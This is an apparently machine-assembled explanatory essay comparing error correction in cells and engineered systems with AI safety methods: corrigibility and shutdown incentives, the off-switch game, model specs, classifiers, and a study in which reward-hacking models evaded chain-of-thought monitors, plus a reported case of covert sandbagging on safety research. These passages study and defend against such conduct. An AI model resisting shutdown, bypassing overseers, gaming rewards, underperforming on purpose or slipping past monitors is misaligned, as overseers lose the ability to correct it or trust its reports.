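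Suppose cells in a population at this barrier make one harmful error per million operations, and the population evolves a second layer that catches 90% of them, so the rate falls to one in ten million. Selection acts on the total error rate, so a mutation that makes either layer slightly worse now does too little harm for selection to remove it. Most mutations that affect a well-tuned part make it worse, and they accumulate until the population has two mediocre layers instead of one good one and the total error rate is back near one in a million.

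In Frank's model, by contrast, the system stays better even though its parts decline. The limit in that model comes from the resources accuracy requires, and a good corrector reduces the resources needed for a given level of safety. Lynch's limit depends on population size, which a new layer doesn't change.

The evidence for Lynch's view is mixed. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (2018) reports that mutation rates are roughly inversely proportional to effective population size over a thousandfold range of sizes, as the drift barrier predicts. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022), bacteria that had lost mismatch repair evolved lower mutation rates by other means. They evidently had unused capacity for accuracy, as expected if one layer had been relaxing selection on the others. The result also suggests that the loss of a layer can sometimes be reversed.

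But *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) found that yeast's mutation rate is well above the drift barrier, and concluded that this refutes the hypothesis. Selection may favour some level of mutation because a few mutations are useful. In a 50,000-generation experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, six of the 12 populations evolved higher mutation rates, and those six adapted faster. If that explanation is right, cells are less accurate than they could be partly because errors help them adapt, but a reactor designer has no such reason to tolerate errors.

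Chance and history may also decide which kind of protection a species has. Masel (2015) describes a model by Rajon and Masel in which cells can either make fewer errors or make each error harmless. For example, they can use helper proteins to fold their proteins correctly, or have proteins that fold correctly without help. Both strategies are stable over a range of population sizes, so two similar populations could keep different strategies indefinitely.

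### What changes when there is a designer

The drift barrier doesn't apply to engineers, because they can fix a fault even if it doesn't affect anyone's number of offspring. They can also foresee a decline and act to prevent it, or scrap the design and start again. Frank notes that evolution usually can't start over, as engineers can, but suggests that human institutions that change gradually may decay in the same way as living systems. Old software that many people have patched could be another case.

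The pressure to economize does carry over from cells to designed systems. Once a monitor catches a part's errors, there is less reason to spend money on making the part accurate, much as people watch automation less closely when it is reliable. Sometimes the saving is deliberate and sound, as when aircraft guidelines allow a less thoroughly assured controller under a highly assured monitor. It becomes a problem if someone later removes the monitor, or uses the controller without it, because the two had a good record together.

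How cells correct errors depends partly on having cells to spare. A yeast colony survives when a damaged cell permanently stops dividing, and a body benefits when a damaged cell kills itself. Engineers can likewise sacrifice one drive in an array, but not an aircraft's only flight-control system.

A designer can also detect that one part is getting worse while the whole system still seems to work. Suppose a controller makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its monitor catches 99% of these errors, so the system fails once in 100,000 hours. If the controller becomes ten times worse, the whole system will still pass a 1,000-hour test about nine times out of ten, but the monitor will have intervened about ten times instead of once. An engineer who counts those interventions, or tests the controller with the monitor disconnected, can see the decline and decide whether to repair the controller.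 Natural selection, by contrast, acts only on how well the whole organism does, so a part can get worse for as long as something else makes up for it.

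## Rules and monitors for trained AI models

Training shapes an AI model somewhat as natural selection shaped the enzymes that copy DNA, without anyone writing down the rules. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model is the controller, and the plant is whatever it acts on, such as a conversation, a company's software or a customer's computer.

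Engineers can read a thermostat's rules and check them one by one, but a language model's rules are spread over billions of weights that nobody can read that way. Its developers can publish a document about how it should behave, but the model doesn't execute that document and may depart from it even if no programmer made a mistake.

A language model may have learned about monitors from its training text and can take them into account, whereas nothing in a thermostat represents the cut-out. Developers may also train a model against its monitor by lowering the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that this training produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

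Suppose a model cheats in two ways, 100 times each, and the monitor catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Training then removes each kind in proportion to how often the monitor catches it, which leaves 10 cases of the first kind and 90 of the second. Alarms drop from 100 to 18, but the cheating has only halved, and the monitor now catches 18% of it instead of 50%.

Many researchers want both good design and monitoring. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and treats design and monitoring as layers of one defence. Other researchers think one layer has to provide most of the protection, and they disagree about which.

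### Getting the goals right first

Yudkowsky distinguishes two routes to a safe AI system. One is to give it exactly the goals that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea he introduced in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition". Such a system would need no monitor, because nobody would have a reason to stop it.

Yudkowsky now considers this route unworkable for a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to write down or teach without several tries. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues on how many bits a safe objective needs supports this view, but it relies on strong assumptions.

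Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, raise a different problem. Even if developers wrote a perfect objective, training would not produce a model that satisfies it perfectly. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error, because a model of limited size can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly.
- Estimation error, because developers train on a limited sample of situations. A model that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when the background changes.
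- Optimisation error, because training stops before it finds the best possible weights.

None of these can be negative, so the total is zero only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

This shows that some error remains, as it does in any real thermostat. Maier and colleagues argue that the error becomes dangerous if developers optimise hard enough, because the model's behaviour can then become the opposite of what they intended, and nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause this. They call for a limit on optimisation. However, they say only that such a reversal is "plausibly" the default, which is weaker than a proof. Training errors would also affect a model trained to accept correction, so the objection applies to that approach as well.

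### A system that accepts correction

Yudkowsky's other route is to build a system that lets people correct it, even though its goals may be wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named this property. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair its safety measures if they break, or at least reports the damage, and it makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

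Most goals give a system a reason to resist correction, because it can't achieve them once it is switched off. Soares and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent maximises a score that rewards shutting down. If they don't, it maximises a different score.

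The two scores are hard to balance. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, and the programmers are equally likely to press the shutdown button or not. The agent expects 5 on average, so it would give up almost 5 to block the button. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, the agent expects 15 on average and would give up almost 5 to get the button pressed. It might do something alarming so that the programmers press it.

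A method called utility indifference is meant to remove both incentives. When somebody presses the button, a correction to the agent's score makes shutting down worth exactly what the agent would have expected to get if nobody had pressed it. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that the method prevents the simple kind of manipulation in the example, but they found two other ways it fails.

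One problem concerns the systems that the agent builds. Suppose it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown, because the correction compensates the agent for any loss if the button is pressed.

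In the other failure, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected score without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 too. Building the arm therefore doubles the agent's expected score without changing how the coin lands.

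Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem would be harder. A 2019 mathematical paper constructed an agent and proved that it meets six conditions, five of them from Soares and colleagues. *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this* emphasises that the proof holds only under certain well-defined boundary conditions.

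Yudkowsky objects more broadly that accepting shutdown conflicts with what makes a system good at achieving goals in general. He compares training a system to accept it to teaching a calculator correct arithmetic except that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in familiar problems and fail in new ones. How well the analogy fits depends on whether trained models pursue goals as consistently as a calculator adds. Soares and colleagues also analyse agents that maximise a fixed score exactly, which language models may not do. They suggest that a solution might require abandoning that framework.

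Some researchers don't think stronger restraints can replace corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let its designers correct it. They think designers shouldn't build a system that would resist them if it could, because a system more capable than its designers might get around restraints they thought were secure, so a monitor would have to be right every time.

### The off-switch game

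*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving the system a reason to accept correction. The robot in the paper tries to do what a person wants but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a person who always allows good actions and stops bad ones is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person instead blocks good actions and allows bad ones at rate e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. The robot does better by deferring than by acting at once as long as e is below 0.4.

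With the same payoffs, a robot that is more confident in the action will tolerate fewer errors:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

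A robot that leans towards acting does better to defer to a person exactly when the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. So the robot should sometimes overrule the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch.

The danger is a robot that is certain of a wrong goal. Suppose it is sure that an action is worth +10 when the true value is −10. If it believes that the person overseeing it ever makes mistakes, it acts without deferring to them, and the person loses 10. If it had deferred to someone who errs 5% of the time, the average loss would have been only 0.5. Knowing the person better doesn't help, because if the robot learns that they would stop the action, it concludes that they would be making a mistake and has more reason to bypass them,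 even if they never actually err.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want isn't useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

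Asking also takes a person's time, which this game leaves out. At 99% confidence, deferring to a perfect overseer gains only 0.1, so if the time each question takes is worth more than that, the robot should act without asking. This would often be the case for an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the best choice. But the original game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

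It also matters what the system is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues describe a system that is uncertain how to give people the most inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would be open to correction on that question. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it treats its definition of the goal as settled.

### Proving safety against a model of the world

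*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards like those regulators set for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and that tests alone can't show that they do. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day.

Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't. Nobody needs to understand the AI system itself, because the verifier can check the system's outputs one at a time.

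Since 2024, AI has made the verifier much easier to build, judging by recent machine-checked proofs of software. The world model and the specification are harder to build. A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict what happens to people who follow the advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

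The first reply is sound, but the guarantee it leaves can be very weak. Suppose a proof covers 10,000 steps and the world model has up to a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. By their formula, the guaranteed probability that the system stays safe throughout falls to 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The second reply shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could build or check one. As for the third, some methods need much weaker assumptions than others. For example, the cut-out on a hot-water tank works without a model of how the thermostat failed.

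Dalrymple and colleagues combine proof with monitoring. In their example of an automated car, monitors check during each journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller specification takes over. This is close to the Simplex architecture. The approach looks most practical where the specification is narrow, as with a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

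### Written principles for ChatGPT and Claude

No developer has a proof of this kind for a general-purpose language model. Developers write down how they want the model to behave and train it accordingly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic relied more on broad principles.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications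 within those limits, and users direct the work within what both allow. The new version omits much of the earlier detailed guidance on style.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes the earlier approach as a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to setting strict rules, and tries to explain any rules it does set. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself and to act well in cases they don't cover. This is a limited version of the first route, getting the goals right.

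Anthropic concedes that specific rules and bright lines have some advantages, such as making a model's actions more predictable. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reports that the constitution keeps a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses the text directly in training to create examples and rank responses.

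The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports a legal scholar's view that the constitution consists mostly of broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, a distinction that Kaplow applied to laws. A standard normally takes more work than a rule each time somebody applies it, but a language model can apply one in seconds. The extra work shifts to monitoring, so hard constraints suit monitors better. A monitor can fairly easily check whether an answer contains instructions for making a pathogen, but checking whether an answer showed good judgment requires much of the same judgment.

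Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that by OpenAI's own account its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and that the company is exploring new training methods. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness because the Spec is meant to guide judgment in cases that instructions don't cover.

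### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Some developers add a separate model, called a classifier, to monitor the main one. It reads each request, each answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it detects forbidden content. Like the cut-out on a water tank, it enforces a narrow specification and has a simple safe state, in this case giving no answer.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers as monitors on 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information from Claude. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a redesign that Anthropic described in January 2026, runs a small check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more computing. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary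 traffic and used one-fortieth as much computing as a simpler version of the new classifier.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, most alarms can be false. Suppose 100 out of ten million conversations are dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of them. It would also block about 5,000 harmless conversations, more than 50 for every dangerous one it caught. That can still be worthwhile, since a false alarm usually only annoys a user, while a miss might help somebody build a weapon. The same error rates would be unacceptable for a classifier that stopped an AI agent halfway through repairing a hospital's computers.

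The success rate per attempt also makes the protection look better than it is against a persistent attacker, who can keep trying different requests. Using several models as classifiers would help less than their separate error rates suggest, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### A wrong reward can disable the monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Earlier experiments found that training a model against such a monitor can make its reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that a wrong reward can make the monitor ineffective even when the monitor is not used in training.

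They trained three openly available models, two from OpenAI and one from Nvidia, on three tasks. In each task, the reward favoured something other than what the instructions asked for:

| Task | What the instructions asked for | What the wrong reward favoured | Final answers that exploited the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% |
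| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people had liked equally | A high score for the answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude | 93–100% |
| Coding | A program that passes all ten tests | A program that passes at least one test and fails at least one | 59–67% |

Yan and Hewitt also trained a control copy of each model with the correct reward. The controls never broke the word limit or favoured Gemini. For 11–15% of the coding problems, they wrote programs that passed only some of the tests, presumably through ordinary mistakes.

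The monitor, another OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna, received the instructions and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. On average, it flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model exploited the wrong reward.

The monitor had little to detect in the models' chains of thought. In the writing task, the models mainly reasoned about staying within the length limit, then wrote answers that could be three times too long. In the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". The reward depended only on the answer, so the models could learn to produce high-reward answers while still discussing the instructions in their reasoning.

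A more capable monitor helped only a little. Yan and Hewitt scored monitors from 0 to 1, with high scores for catching exploitation without raising false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.13, compared with 0.04 for an older, weaker model. In the judging task, the better monitor caught no more cases, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company had produced each answer.

The open contradiction between the instructions and the reward doesn't explain the problem either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions, the average score hardly changed, falling from 0.21 to 0.19. One model became easier to monitor because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which showed that the answer would be long.

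The researchers' remedy is to work out what the reward favours and teach the model to mention it. During the first training run, they save answers and rewards for 50 questions. They show another model the five questions on which the rewards varied most, and it suggests eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to its instructions. Then they restart training and include this description in half of the attempts, but teach the model to produce the resulting reasoning without seeing it.

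With this method, the monitor flagged 85% of the cases instead of 18%. The chains of thought now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The method's main advantage over earlier ones is that it doesn't require knowing in advance what is wrong with the reward.

The remedy also increased false alarms. According to the inferred description for the correctly trained judges, the reward favoured an exact tie regardless of quality. This was accurate, because people had liked the two answers equally, but it sounded like cheating, so the monitor flagged models that were doing what Yan and Hewitt intended. The remedy did not stop the bad behaviour either. The average rate of exploitation fell only from 87% to 79%, mostly because one model exceeded the word limit less often.

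A simple word-count program would have caught every violation in the writing task. But a developer who had thought of that check could have used it as the reward. The wrong reward is a shared cause of failure because it teaches the model the wrong behaviour and leaves the monitor with uninformative reasoning. The inferred descriptions may therefore be more useful to developers than to the monitor. A developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini "regardless of response quality" can correct the reward and retrain the model.

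Yan and Hewitt made their rewards wrong in a simple, consistent way so they could measure the effect. A real reward is more likely to be right in most cases and wrong in a few, and the experiments don't show how well the monitor would work with such a reward. They do show that designers can't assume good monitoring will make up for careless rewards.

### Monitors in use at AI companies

Developers already monitor the models that the public and their own staff use. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

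Anthropic has begun to monitor what happens inside its models as well as what they write. Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), explains that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be practical. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on these translations. The translations might reveal a preference that the written reasoning leaves out, such as the bias towards Gemini, but they can also be wrong. Anthropic's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
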